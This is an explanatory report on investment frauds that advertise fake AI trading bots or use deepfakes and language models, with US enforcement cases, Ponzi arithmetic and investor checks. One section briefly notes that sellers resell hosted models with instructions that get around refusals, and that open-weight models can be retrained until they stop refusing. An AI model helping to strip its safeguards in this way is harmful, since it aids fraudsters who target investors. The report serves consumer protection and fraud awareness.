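# Investment fraud that uses AI as a selling point and as a tool

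## How investment fraud works and where AI enters it

Investment fraud means taking people's money by lying to them about an investment. The investment may not exist, or it may be real but the seller lies about what it earns, how risky it is or where the money goes. This kind of fraud is far older than computers, and the way it works has changed little in a century.

Investment fraud involves artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. Some fraudsters advertise an AI that does not exist, typically a program that supposedly trades currencies or crypto at a steady profit. Others use real AI to deceive victims. They make deepfakes, which are videos, images or audio in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they never did, and present them as endorsements. Or they use a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-writing system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write the messages that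 keep a victim interested.

### Three basic forms

In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, who persuaded Americans to invest in a postage stamp speculation in the 1920s. According to *Ponzi Scheme*, an investor-education page of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), many organisers invest nothing. Because these schemes have little or no real income, they need a constant flow of new deposits and tend to collapse when recruiting slows or many investors ask for their money at once.

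The fraud can last for years as long as most investors leave their supposed profits in their accounts. Suppose an organiser takes in $1 million, promises 10% a month and invests none of it. If every investor withdraws the profit each month, $100,000 goes out each time and the money runs out after ten months, even if the organiser steals nothing. If they all leave the profit in their accounts, their statements add up to about $3.1 million after a year, while the bank still holds the same $1 million.

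Mirror Trading International promised returns of ten per cent a month. A 2024 advisory on AI and trading bots from the CFTC (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and other derivatives) describes how Cornelius Steynberg, a South African, took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people over about three years. People could join with $100 in bitcoin and earned bonuses for bringing in friends. Steynberg told customers that a proprietary bot traded currencies for them. Very little trading took place, and he faked their balances with demo accounts in MetaTrader, a common trading program whose demo mode uses pretend money.

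On a fake trading platform, the prices and trades are invented as well as the balance. The fraudster builds a website or phone app that looks like a brokerage or cryptocurrency exchange, directs the victim to it, and controls everything it displays. The victim's deposit goes straight to the fraudster. Operators sometimes let a victim withdraw a small sum early on, which persuades the victim to deposit more. When the victim asks for a large withdrawal, the operator finds reasons to refuse, such as a frozen account or a tax that must be paid first, and some of these are ways to take more money. A rush of withdrawals would ruin a Ponzi organiser, who has to keep paying investors, but it does much less harm to a platform operator who never meant to return the money.

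Fraudsters lead many victims to such platforms through romance baiting, also called pig butchering, in which they first build a friendship or romance with the victim online. Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficked.

Other fraudsters sell assets that they do not hold. Zuckerman Law's *What is a Ponzi scheme?* describes a man named Adams, whose company, MT Properties, sold investors the right to harvest timber on particular pieces of land. The company had never obtained those rights. Adams forged the timber documents and spent the money on property developments and on himself. He also used new investors' money to pay earlier ones, which made the fraud a Ponzi scheme as well. It lasted at least 15 years and did not require AI. Pre-IPO shares, meaning shares in a company not yet listed on a stock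 exchange, are well suited to the same kind of fraud because buyers often get them through a fund whose manager says it holds the shares. The buyers own a claim on the fund and have no easy way to check what it holds.

### The claim, the tool and the asset

In the Mirror Trading case, Steynberg used claims about the technology to attract money. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, a joint alert by the SEC, the association of state securities regulators and FINRA (which oversees American stockbrokers), describes an increase in frauds of this type. The CFTC has seen sellers of trading algorithms advertise absurd results, such as returns of tens of thousands of per cent or a 100% rate of winning trades.

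Claims about AI may be part of why investors believe fraudulent promoters. The SEC's warning signs for Ponzi schemes include returns that stay positive whatever the market does and strategies too secret or complex to understand. An AI trading bot, software that supposedly trades automatically using AI, gives promoters an excuse for both. They can credit the bot for the steady returns and refuse to let anyone examine it because it is proprietary.

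AI washing means making false or inflated claims about a product's or company's use of AI to attract money. A company that does this is not necessarily stealing the money and may otherwise run a genuine business. In 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers with advertising that they used AI in their investment process when, according to the agency, they could not do so.

AI is a tool when fraudsters use it to produce messages, faces, voices or documents. The CFTC (2025) lists fake images and videos, live video chats, social media profiles, identity documents and websites that imitate real trading platforms. The agency states that generative AI is making convincing scams easier to create. This is plausible, but it comes from a customer warning that doesn't measure how much easier it has become or how many more people lose money as a result.

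AI can also be the asset, when the seller offers a stake in a company that builds it. The technology may be real while the seller lies about owning the shares or about what they are worth. The Alabama Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* (2024) describes a version with publicly traded stock, called "pump and dump". Promoters make claims that drive up the price, then sell their own shares before the excitement ends. The price usually drops and the remaining investors lose most of their money, although the shares they bought were real, unlike the timber sold to Adams's customers.

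One fraud can combine all of these roles. A deepfake of a famous investor might advertise a trading bot that does not exist, and the people behind it might later offer the same victims shares in an AI company. The roles are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Where AI is only a claim, there is no model to restrict, so even perfect safeguards at every AI developer would not have protected Steynberg's customers.

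### Who controls the model

When fraudsters use real AI, the chance of stopping them depends on who has a copy of the model. A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are the many numbers its developer adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore guard against misuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking users' identities and closing accounts. But much of a fraudster's work looks innocent on its own. A warm good-morning message or the text for a brokerage's home page reads the same whether or not the person behind it is honest. A user who loses one account can also try to open another.

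The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer can best prevent misuse before publication, by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by deciding not to release it. Afterwards, it cannot recall the copies or watch what people do with them, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A licence may forbid fraud, but it is unlikely to deter someone already committing it. Other companies then have some control, since a business that rents out computing power can drop a customer and a website that distributes altered models can take them down.

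A leaked model is one whose parameters became public without the developer's permission. Once copies circulate, the developer is in much the same position as if it had published the parameters, except that it never agreed to the risk and may not have prepared the model for public use. It could have guarded the files better or given them to fewer people. After the leak, it can ask websites to remove their copies, but it has little hope of reaching those on private machines.

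An uncensored model is one that someone has altered or configured so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. It may be an open-weight or leaked model running on the fraudster's own computer, where no developer can cut off access. A seller can also take an ordinary hosted model, add instructions that get around its refusals, and resell access under a new, more sinister name. The original developer can still find and close that seller's account, so determining who could have stopped an "uncensored" chatbot requires knowing which model the chatbot uses.

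### The agencies and what their cases prove

Three US federal agencies, the SEC, the CFTC and the Justice Department, bring many of the large cases. The SEC covers securities, such as stocks and stakes in investment funds. The CFTC covers derivatives and also pursues fraud in currency trading and crypto. The SEC and CFTC bring civil cases, in which they can seek fines, repayment and bans, and must show that their account is more likely true than not. A prison sentence requires a criminal case, which the Justice Department brings and must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

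The same conduct can lead to cases from prosecutors, the SEC and the CFTC. In November 2026 all three filed cases over Backward Hat Capital, an Indiana firm that told investors it traded currencies by algorithm. Prosecutors said the firm raised more than $600 million, and the SEC put the amount at $560 million (Gioino, *'Let's do 9.91'*, 2026). The CFTC put the alleged fraud at $550 million (Newsroom America, *CFTC Charges 11 Companies and Two Indiana Executives in $550 Million Fraud*, 2026). All of these are allegations.

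A complaint, the document that opens such a case, sets out what an agency or prosecutor intends to prove. The SEC says in *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) that it acts only after an investigation has indicated a past or imminent violation. When the complaint is filed, however, the defendant has not answered it and no court has tested the evidence at trial. A judge may quickly freeze assets or appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a firm's property, but these are provisional steps to protect the money.

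A settlement is a bargain. The defendant agrees to terms, and a court or the agency turns them into an order. The SEC gets a fast and certain result, and in exchange gives up the chance to have a court make findings of fact. For the most part it does not require defendants to admit anything. The two advisers accused of AI washing settled in this way, as JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reported, neither admitting nor denying the SEC's findings. (The "findings" in a settled SEC order are the agency's own.)

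From 1972, the SEC required defendants who settled not to deny its allegations publicly. It dropped that rule on 18 May 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026), and it will not enforce the promises in older settlements either. The practical change may be small, since the SEC knew of no case that it had asked a court to reopen over a broken promise. But a defendant can now pay a penalty and announce the next day that the allegations were false. A settlement establishes only what the agency alleged and what the defendant accepted to end the matter.

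A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant does not respond. The judge generally treats the factual allegations as admitted, and the order has full legal force even though nobody argued the defendant's side. The CFTC's case against Steynberg ended this way in 2023.

A conviction is the firmest of these outcomes because it requires a guilty plea or a verdict on the evidence. Adams pleaded guilty to securities fraud and received almost 20 years in prison. Law360's *Fake High-Tech Trader Who Raised $3.7M, Fled, Gets 51 Mos* concerns an electrical engineer turned trader who stole from the backers of a bogus "high-tech" profit model and fled to Europe before a Manhattan judge sentenced him. But even a conviction may settle little about AI, because the court has to decide whether the defendant lied to investors to get their money. That can depend on whether a trading program existed,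 but it seldom depends on which program wrote the emails.

### What to ask of a case

It is hardest to show that AI made a fraud possible, because Ponzi schemes and forged ownership papers worked well without it. A better candidate is a live video call in which the fraudster uses AI to appear as someone else. To show that AI made a fraud cheaper, we would need to know how many conversations one worker in a scam compound can keep going with and without a language model. To show that it made a fraud more persuasive, we would need to compare people who met the AI version with people who met another version, and court files rarely contain that comparison. Mirror Trading's customers heard about a bot, but they also saw growing balances and earned bonuses for recruiting their friends, and we can't tell from the CFTC's account which of these persuaded them.

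Several organizations might be able to stop an investment fraud, but few of them see more than their own part of it. The developer of a hosted model may see the fraudster's requests, a social media company the advertisement, a bank or crypto exchange the payments, and a regulator the complaints from people who cannot get their money out.

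## Backward Hat Capital and other AI trading schemes that did not trade as claimed

### Mirror Trading International

Promoters were selling access to trading bots years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The CFTC dates Cornelius Steynberg's fraud at Mirror Trading International from May 2018 to March 2021. He could run it without working AI, using only a website, some demo-account screens and members willing to recruit their friends.

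In a complaint filed in Texas in 2022, the CFTC counted at least 29,421 bitcoin in deposits to Mirror Trading. It valued them at $1.73 billion, using the price at the end of the period, about $59,000 each. But Mirror Trading collapsed in December 2020, when bitcoin was still below $30,000, so the deposits were probably worth less than half of the $1.73 billion when members made them. Using that figure therefore makes Mirror Trading look larger than it was in comparisons with schemes that took dollars.

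In the default judgment of April 2023, a federal judge ordered Steynberg to pay $1.73 billion in restitution and an equal penalty.

Liquidators in South Africa recovered about 1,281 bitcoin from FXChoice, a broker in Belize that had frozen Mirror Trading's account. The company had therefore dealt with a real broker at some point, but the recovered bitcoin was about 4% of the total the CFTC counted. In 2023, the High Court in Cape Town held that the business was unlawful and its agreements with members void, which helped the liquidators pursue people who had withdrawn more than they put in.

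### Backward Hat Capital

Backward Hat Capital made a similar offer to far fewer people, who invested about $250,000 each on average. Phillip Williams and Devin Johnson founded the firm in Indiana in 2022. Williams worked as an investment adviser until January 2025. According to the SEC, Johnson's earlier experience was in selling used sneakers. Prosecutors have charged both men with securities fraud and two counts of conspiracy, and the most serious charges carry up to 20 years in prison. No court has yet ruled on whether they committed fraud, and they are presumed innocent.

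The firm told investors that it would convert their money into crypto and use it for high-frequency currency trading, according to the SEC announcement described in Stone's *Backward Hat Capital* (2026). The trading was supposedly arbitrage, buying something in one place and selling it in another to profit from a small price difference. The SEC alleges that the firm called the strategy AI-driven and said it always returned at least 6% a month. The funds' marketers also mentioned Williams's Series 7 licence to sell securities, which the SEC says he had not held since 2020.

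Some of the investors were Williams's advisory clients, and many others came through a network of promoters who sold stakes in the funds. *백워드 햇, 10월 이후 약 3억 5,000만 달러는 코인 전환 없이 모였다* (채, 2026), a Korean news report on the complaints, puts the promoters' share at more than $50 million, or about 9% of what the SEC says the funds raised. Johnson later raised money on similar terms through two more series of funds, one of which he called AI Capital.

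Investors followed their supposed profits on an online dashboard, and prosecutors allege that Williams chose the numbers. Gioino reports that an employee texted him each month to ask what return to post. In May 2026 the employee suggested 10.01% for the "aggressive" fund. Williams asked for the previous month's figure, which was 9.51%, and settled on 9.91%. Compounded monthly, that rate would more than triple an investment in a year.

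According to the SEC, the funds raised about $210 million from July 2022 to September 2025. The firm sent about $109 million of it to an account at Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, where it bought crypto as promised. More than $56 million then went on to personal crypto accounts belonging to Williams, Johnson and a third party. About $40 million reached three other platforms, where someone used part of it to trade crypto. Little or none went into currencies.

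From October 2025 the funds raised roughly another $350 million in about a year. None of it went to Coinbase, so the firm had apparently stopped taking even the first step of its advertised strategy. Across both periods, about 7% of the money reached a platform where the firm might have traded it after conversion.

The SEC says Backward Hat paid more than $250 million to earlier investors and more than $220 million to Williams, Johnson and their companies, together over 83% of the total. The agency estimates that Williams took more than $147 million and Johnson more than $45 million. They allegedly spent investors' money on exotic cars, houses, private flights and Johnson's gambling. About $31 million went to Droplight, which Williams had co-founded and which sponsored racing cars and motorcycles.

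The payments to investors also mean that they lost much less than was raised. If investors put in $560 million and got back $250 million, their combined loss is at most about $310 million before any recovery. The losses will be very uneven, since some people may have withdrawn more than they deposited and others nothing.

The firm also gave investors documents headed "Independent Financial Audit". According to the SEC, Joseph Anderson wrote them. He ran a training and consulting firm in Denver and was not an accountant. He was also Droplight's chief executive and received about $2.5 million of investors' money. Anderson reported that one fund held $246 million on 31 July 2025 and that bank statements confirmed it. The SEC says the fund's bank account held $1.00 that day. Anderson's figure also exceeded the $210 million that the SEC says all the funds together had raised by the end of September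 2025.

By the summer of 2026 investors were waiting for withdrawals. Williams blamed problems that an honest fund might have: changes in international requirements, then a transition between prime brokers (the firms that hold assets and arrange trades for funds), and finally, on 13 November, a "third-party identity validator". In October he drafted an email telling investors that the standard processing time was 15 to 25 business days. The SEC says the firm and related accounts held about $500,000 on 9 October. Backward Hat was still telling newcomers, including an undercover agent from the Internal Revenue Service (the US tax authority), that it was open for investment.

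The prosecutors' total of more than $600 million is well above the SEC's and the CFTC's, although all three count more than 2,000 investors. The Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Charged In $600 Million Ponzi Scheme* (2026) does not explain the difference, and EconoTimes' *SEC Freezes Assets in Alleged $560 Million Backward Hat Fraud* (2026) reports both the prosecutors' and the SEC's figures without reconciling them.

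The agencies may have counted different funds or stopped counting on different dates. Newsroom America reported that the CFTC built its case around 11 companies that it treats as one business, while prosecutors refer more loosely to a collection of funds. A broader count may not fully explain the difference, because the prosecutors' other figures are lower than the SEC's. Prosecutors say more than $200 million went to existing investors, more than $130 million to Williams and more than $40 million to Johnson. These are minimums, so they don't contradict the SEC's figures. The SEC's total is more useful for calculations because the agency also published a breakdown.

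### Why Backward Hat needed new money

A return of 6% a month compounds to about 101% a year (1.06^12 ≈ 2.012). At that rate, $1 million becomes more than $1 billion in ten years. Anyone who owned such an algorithm could have grown rich from a modest stake of their own, without paying promoters 9% of the money raised.

If the firm earned nothing and every investor withdrew the 6% each month, the full deposits would last just under 17 months (100 ÷ 6). But the founders' $220 million was about 39% of the $560 million. If they took that share first, the remaining 61% would last about ten months. If the promoters also took their 9%, the money would last less than nine months.

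Only new deposits can extend this. Each month the firm owes 6% of all the deposits it has ever taken, and it can use 61 cents of each new dollar to pay. It therefore needs new deposits each month of at least 0.06 ÷ 0.61, or nearly 10%, of its total deposits so far. At that rate, the total has to roughly triple every year.

Backward Hat's total did grow at close to that pace at the end, from about $210 million to $560 million in around a year. If deposits rose evenly over those twelve months, paying every investor 6% a month would have cost about $277 million in that year alone. The SEC puts payments to investors over all four years at a little over $250 million, so the firm could not have been paying everybody, and many investors must have left their supposed profits in the funds.

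That kept the scheme going, but it also increased what the firm would owe. An investor who put in $1,000 in July 2022 and left it there at 6% a month would have seen a balance of about $19,500 by October 2026. The $500,000 that the SEC found in the accounts that month would have covered less than half a day of 6% monthly returns on $560 million, not counting compounding or the return of investors' original deposits.

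Promising lower returns delays a scheme's collapse. A fund that promises 20% a year and earns nothing can pay investors out of their own deposits for five years, as long as nobody steals any of the money or asks for the principal. Promising higher returns attracts money faster, and Backward Hat's founders allegedly took more than a third of what came in.

### Nathan Fuller's bots

Nathan Fuller, of Cypress, Texas, allegedly promised far more than Backward Hat did. The SEC (2026) accuses him of raising about $12.3 million from around 150 people between October 2022 and mid-2024 through a company called Privvy Investments. He allegedly claimed to have proprietary AI-based bots that carried out high-frequency arbitrage between crypto trading platforms. The SEC says he told some investors to expect returns of 40% to 50% within 30 to 45 days and guaranteed others that their money would double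 in as little as 21 days. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $131 million in a year if the gains were reinvested.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026), Fuller also described several layers of protection, including a money-transmitter licence, surety bonds (under which one party promises to pay if another fails to) and insurance from the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC does not insure crypto investments. An investor who didn't know that might have believed that the bot would earn profits and the government would cover any losses.

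The SEC's figures account for about $12.1 million, nearly all of the money Fuller raised. He allegedly spent at least $6.2 million on himself, including about $1 million on a house and other sums on gambling, trading cards and a Jeep. He allegedly used about $5.5 million more for Ponzi-like payments to investors. He spent only about $380,000, or 3% of what he raised, on crypto, according to CoinGeek's report on the complaint. He bought it without AI bots and made no profit.

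The SEC said the bots "did not function as represented", which leaves unclear whether Fuller had any bots at all. Whether he did made little difference to his investors, because a bot trading with 3% of the fund would have needed a profit of more than 16 times that money to pay a 50% return on the whole fund.

Fuller also allegedly reassured investors with fake account statements and with letters from organisations that did not exist. In announcing the case, the SEC said that AI was part of his sales pitch, but it did not say that he used AI tools to forge these documents. Language models that could write a passable business letter were publicly available by late 2022, but people can forge letters and account statements without them, so the SEC's public account gives no basis for concluding that Fuller used AI for the forgeries.

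### A supercomputer and other versions of the offer

These offers differ more in the technology they advertise than in the underlying scheme. Brent Kovar ran a Las Vegas company, Profit Connect, that told investors an "artificial intelligence supercomputer" was choosing their investments. The SEC sued the company in 2021, alleging that it had promised fixed returns of 20% to 30% a year and had hardly any income apart from investors' deposits. Kovar was convicted in 2026, which makes the case against him better established than those against Fuller and Backward Hat.

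PGI Global sold membership packages and paid members to recruit others, much as Mirror Trading had. According to the SEC's 2025 complaint against its founder, Ramil Palafox, the company raised about $198 million in 2020 and 2021 for crypto and currency trading. An SEC official referred to its "supposed" AI-powered auto-trading platform. Palafox allegedly took more than $57 million of the money and bought Lamborghinis, among other things. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and money laundering in a separate criminal case.

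Other sellers have raised smaller amounts with similar claims. In 2023 the SEC won a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a defendant while a case continues, against Mina Tadrus and his company. According to Akin Gump's *SEC Secures Preliminary Injunction Related to Alleged AI Investment Scam* (2023), the SEC alleged that he raised more than $5 million, partly from members of a religious community, for a hedge fund that would use AI-based high-frequency trading models. In 2025 the SEC sued Calvin Guess and Marcus Ligon of 5 Fruits Enterprises in Las Vegas, who had advertised bots for trading options. The SEC alleges that the two men had no automated trading technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025).

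Several of these schemes began before ChatGPT was available to the public. Backward Hat started raising money in July 2022 and Fuller that October, and Mirror Trading, PGI Global and Profit Connect had already collapsed or closed by then. Generative AI cannot have inspired their sales pitches, though excitement about it may have made them easier to sell later. Backward Hat raised most of its money in 2025 and 2026, but by then it also had a longer record of payments and well-paid promoters, which may also have helped.

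### What the AI claim did for the seller

The AI claim helped make the returns believable. A human trader who never had a losing month should arouse suspicion. People know that computers react faster than humans and don't panic, so the same record is easier to accept when the seller attributes it to a machine. Claiming to use arbitrage also helps, because in theory a trader who buys and sells at the same moment to profit from a price difference takes very little risk. In practice, many well-funded firms compete for these differences and seldom leave much for a small fund in Indiana or Texas.

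The claim also made the seller's own background less important. Investors might be more willing to trust a former sneaker dealer with their savings if they thought he only ran the company while an algorithm traded the currencies. By contrast, the SEC (2026) alleges that Sudheesh Nambiar, a day trader in California, raised about $43 million by misrepresenting his own skill and success as a trader.

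Even honest quantitative funds, which trade by mathematical models, refuse to show outsiders their code because competitors could copy it, so an investor can't treat that refusal as evidence of fraud. A dishonest seller can use the same excuse to withhold trading records and the bank balance, although no competitor could use these to rebuild the algorithm.

It is much harder to show that the AI label brought in extra money. The Department of Justice does not mention AI in announcing the charges against Williams and Johnson. It refers to a "proprietary trading algorithm", a phrase that a brochure could have used twenty years ago. The SEC (2023) alleges that Matthew Ellison-Meade made a similar pitch at Baycap.io, raising $2.8 million by offering high returns at very little risk from a proprietary algorithm, and then spent the money on himself and on Ponzi payments.

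| Seller | What supposedly made the profit | Raised | Investors | Average per investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward Hat | AI-driven currency trading | About $560 million | Over 2,000 | Under $280,000 |
| Nambiar | His own trading skill | About $43 million | Over 400 | Under $108,000 |
| Ellison-Meade | A proprietary algorithm | About $2.8 million | 31 | About $90,000 |
| Fuller | AI-based trading bots | About $12.3 million | About 150 | About $82,000 |
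| 5 Fruits | Automated bots | $4.7 million | Over 140 | Under $34,000 |

If claiming to use AI gave sellers a powerful advantage, those who did so might have raised more from each investor. Backward Hat did, but Nambiar, who didn't claim to use a bot, allegedly raised more per investor than Fuller or 5 Fruits. Five cases are far too few to show whether the claim helped. They also differ in how long they ran, how wealthy the investors were and how much the sellers paid promoters, and they exclude sellers who were never caught.

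Backward Hat's investors had reasons for confidence besides AI. Some knew Williams as their financial adviser, many could read what appeared to be an independent audit, and some had withdrawn money successfully. The AI claim probably did more to explain how Backward Hat could earn so much than to persuade anyone that the money was safe. The founders relied on forms of evidence that long predate AI to persuade investors of that.

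### Which checks would have exposed the schemes

An investor, or someone acting for one, can make these checks without understanding AI. They need to find out who holds the money, whether the trades took place and who has confirmed both. Sellers can fake the answer to each question, as Backward Hat allegedly did, so the answers have to come from someone the seller does not control.

Investors are safer when an independent bank or broker holds their assets and sends them statements directly. The manager can tell the bank or broker to trade but can't withdraw the money for private use. Mirror Trading's members sent their bitcoin to the company itself, and Fuller could spend investors' deposits, as could Backward Hat's founders. An investor who insisted on independent custody would have rejected all three schemes, even without knowing whether the claims about the bot were true.

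A broker could have confirmed that most of Mirror Trading's balances came from demo accounts, with almost no real trading behind them. Asking for brokerage records would also have exposed 5 Fruits, because anyone who trades listed options does so through a broker that records each order. In Fuller's case, records from the crypto platforms would have shown about $380,000 of purchases when there should have been constant trading of millions of dollars.

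Partial records can mislead investors, however. An investor who asked Backward Hat in 2024 for evidence that it was converting deposits into crypto might have received genuine Coinbase statements showing tens of millions of dollars. Those would have confirmed the first step of the advertised strategy. The investor would have had to trace the money from Coinbase to the next account to discover that little or no currency trading followed. Some of the money went from there to the founders.

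A real auditor does that tracing. It confirms balances directly with the bank, and would have learned that an account supposedly holding $246 million held one dollar. Backward Hat's investors did receive an audit report, but they also needed to look up the person who signed it. US states publish the names of licensed accountants, and Anderson was not licensed. A search for his name might also have turned up Droplight and his connection to Williams.

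Stone recommends looking up the auditor independently and checking advisers through Investor.gov, the SEC's site for investors. An investor could also have looked for Williams's Series 7 licence in BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public database of brokers. Discovering that he advertised a licence he hadn't held for years would not have proved fraud, but it would have been a good reason to ask for the bank statements.

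The most useful check on Profit Connect and PGI Global was to find out where their income came from. Kovar could have shown visitors a room full of hardware without proving that it earned anything. Bank records would have shown that nearly all the money coming into Profit Connect came from investors. If PGI Global's trading was real, its accounts should have shown profits large enough to cover what it paid its members.

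Fuller's investors could have checked his promises with a few phone calls. The FDIC would have told them that it does not insure crypto trading, and a surety company can confirm whether a bond exists. The SEC alleges that Fuller fabricated correspondence from phony entities, so investors would have had to find the phone numbers themselves.

A small test withdrawal, a check many cautious people rely on, would not have exposed any of the Ponzi schemes. Backward Hat paid out more than $250 million before it fell behind on payments, and each successful withdrawal gave investors another reason to keep the rest of their money invested.

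## Cryptoaiml and investment clubs on WhatsApp

On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued two companies, Cryptoaiml Ltd. and Cryptoaiml Capital Foundation, in federal court in Manhattan. It alleges that they took about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors across the United States between August 2024 and March 2025, an average of less than $42,000 each. No court has ruled on the allegations. Whoever ran Cryptoaiml used the names of real finance professionals, and the SEC has named no individual defendants. In the Backward Hat case, prosecutors knew whom to charge because Phillip Williams and Devin Johnson had raised money under their own names.

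### From the group chat to the frozen account

The fraud centred on WhatsApp groups that looked like investment clubs. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) picks up the SEC's account after investors had joined the groups. In a similar case that the SEC filed in November 2026, people arrived through social media advertisements, according to *Fake Crypto Trading Platforms Took $37 Million Through Group Chats, SEC Says* (Stone, 2026).

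The SEC alleges that someone in a group called "Citadel AI Community" posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large Wall Street trading firm, using biographical details from the firm's website. An investor who looked up the president would have found a matching career. An "assistant" in the chat said she was from "Miami, USA" and had graduated from Harvard. In another group, someone posed as an adviser from Raymond James, a brokerage and wealth-management firm. The SEC says neither the firms nor the real professionals had any part in the scheme.

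The group leaders then offered trading signals, which are tips on what to buy or sell and when. They said that AI generated the signals and that 98% were accurate. Even if that figure were true, it would not guarantee a profit. A trader who gains 1% on each of 98 trades and loses half their money on each of two others ends up about a third poorer. People who control a fake platform can also make any signal look successful, because they decide what the customer's account shows.

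The leaders told VIP members that Citadel Securities would bear up to 90% of their trading risks and that the team would compensate any loss. FINRA forbids American brokers from guaranteeing customers against losses, so this promise should have been a warning.

Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that some people in the chats posed as fellow investors and posted about their big gains. Backward Hat allegedly relied on real withdrawals to look sound, but the operators of a group chat can cheaply invent both the investors and their profits.

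Investors who opened accounts on the Cryptoaiml platform saw growing balances, but the SEC says no trading took place there. The operators allegedly pressed them to sell investments in their brokerage and 401(k) retirement accounts. Some investors cashed in employee stock options after the operators told them that trading crypto on the platform was safer than the stock market and would earn them more.

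When investors tried to withdraw money, the operators told them their accounts were "locked" or "frozen" and demanded further payments to unlock them. A platform that held an investor's balance could deduct a fee from it, but these balances were fake, so the operators had to ask for new money.

The SEC traced almost $12 million in crypto, about 96% of the total, through four wallet addresses and then out of the country. Investors wired most of the rest to American bank accounts belonging to four other businesses, including Enjoy Time. The operators described these businesses as "market makers" or "cooperative suppliers". From those accounts, the money went to companies in the United Arab Emirates and to Chinese companies' US accounts.

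### What a Form D is

In the United States, a company that sells securities must register the offering with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Registration requires detailed disclosures, which SEC staff can review before the sale. A company files a short notice, called Form D, when it relies on certain exemptions, usually to sell privately to wealthy investors. The form lists the company's name and address, its officers and promoters, the size of the offering and the exemption it is using. The company can file it up to 15 days after the first sale.

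The SEC publishes Form D filings without approving the company or checking that its statements are true, so a filing on the SEC's website proves only that somebody submitted it. A company files Form D to claim an exemption from registration, which is almost the opposite of what Cryptoaiml told its customers.

Within 14 days of incorporating, Cryptoaiml filed a Form D and registered as a money services business (MSB) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that works against money laundering. Firms that transmit money or exchange currency have to register with FinCEN, and neither that registration nor a Form D filing is an endorsement. The operators displayed both filings on Cryptoaiml's website and called the company "a legitimate platform certified by the SEC as well as the MSB", although an MSB is a category of company and cannot certify anybody.

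The Form D listed a "James Peat" as executive officer, director and promoter. The SEC says that Peat does not appear to exist, that someone forged the notarisation of his signature, and that neither Cryptoaiml company did business at the address it gave.

This trick can fool a careful investor who follows the common advice to check an investment with the regulator. Anyone who searched the SEC's website for Cryptoaiml could have found a genuine record of a false form. It is more useful to check whether the person giving advice is registered to do so, and then whether that person is really the one sending the messages.

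Other fraudsters have allegedly used Form ADV, on which investment advisers report their business to the SEC. Some advisers to private funds, called exempt reporting advisers, don't have to register but still file parts of the form. In August 2026 the SEC sued 38 supposed advisers over false filings (SEC, *False Forms ADV Filings*, 2026). Many had reported ownership structures and figures identical or nearly identical to those of other filers. They said that one of two accounting firms had audited their funds, but the SEC could find neither firm in any public registry. One of the 38 was called LinkedIn Research Institute.

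Some fraudsters also forge the SEC's approval. In October 2026 the agency sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange, two Colorado companies that foreign operators allegedly ran and promoted with false SEC filings (Newsfile, 2026). The operators allegedly also used fake SEC certificates and fake AI trading signals to raise more than $130 million from tens of thousands of people (Romero, 2026). They promised returns of 60% a month, which would turn $1,000 into about $281,000 in a year.

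### TSAI and the Morocoin clubs

On the day it sued Cryptoaiml, the SEC also sued TSAI Pro Ltd. and TSAI Capital Foundation. TSAI's customers paid to rent bots that would supposedly use AI to trade for them, and TSAI told them that the SEC oversaw it. Customers lost more than $2.5 million, and the SEC says no trading took place on this platform either. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) puts the total for the two schemes at $15.3 million or more.

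The SEC had described the group-chat method in more detail nine months earlier, when it sued three fake trading platforms and four investment clubs over the loss of at least $14 million. According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), each club had a "professor", who commented on markets, and an "assistant", who dealt with members day to day. After gaining members' trust, the two directed them to a particular platform.

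| Club | Platform | Club active | Traced losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Wealth | Morocoin | January to June 2024 | $6.6 million |
| Lane Wealth | Morocoin | January to June 2024 | $3.1 million |
| Zenith | Cirkor | July 2024 to January 2025 | $3.7 million |
| AI Investment Education Foundation | Berge | July 2024 to January 2025 | $0.7 million |

The SEC traced crypto losses to 57 investors and losses in ordinary money to 26. Some people may be in both groups, so the average loss per investor was between about $169,000 and $246,000, at least four times the average at Cryptoaiml. These figures cover only the investors the SEC had identified by then.

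Most of the losses came from what the clubs called security token offerings and from withdrawal fees. The professors compared these offerings to a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Members could buy new crypto tokens from NeuralNet, SatCommTech and HumanBlock, three companies that did not exist. One Morocoin customer bought NeuralNet tokens at $2 and watched the price in his account rise to more than $16.

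The platforms also offered loans to buy more tokens. One investor gave $18,900 in cash to a courier, wired $97,000 and supposedly borrowed $800,000 through Cirkor. She came to believe that she had made more than $25 million. Cirkor had not lent her any money, but the supposed loan gave the operators an excuse to demand that she repay it with money from outside her account before she could withdraw. Repaying $800,000 may seem reasonable to someone who thinks she has $25 million.

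The clubs acted as guarantors for the loans, which let them appeal to members' loyalty. Lane Wealth's assistant warned that the club would go bankrupt if everyone failed to repay. Investors who repaid still could not withdraw their money.

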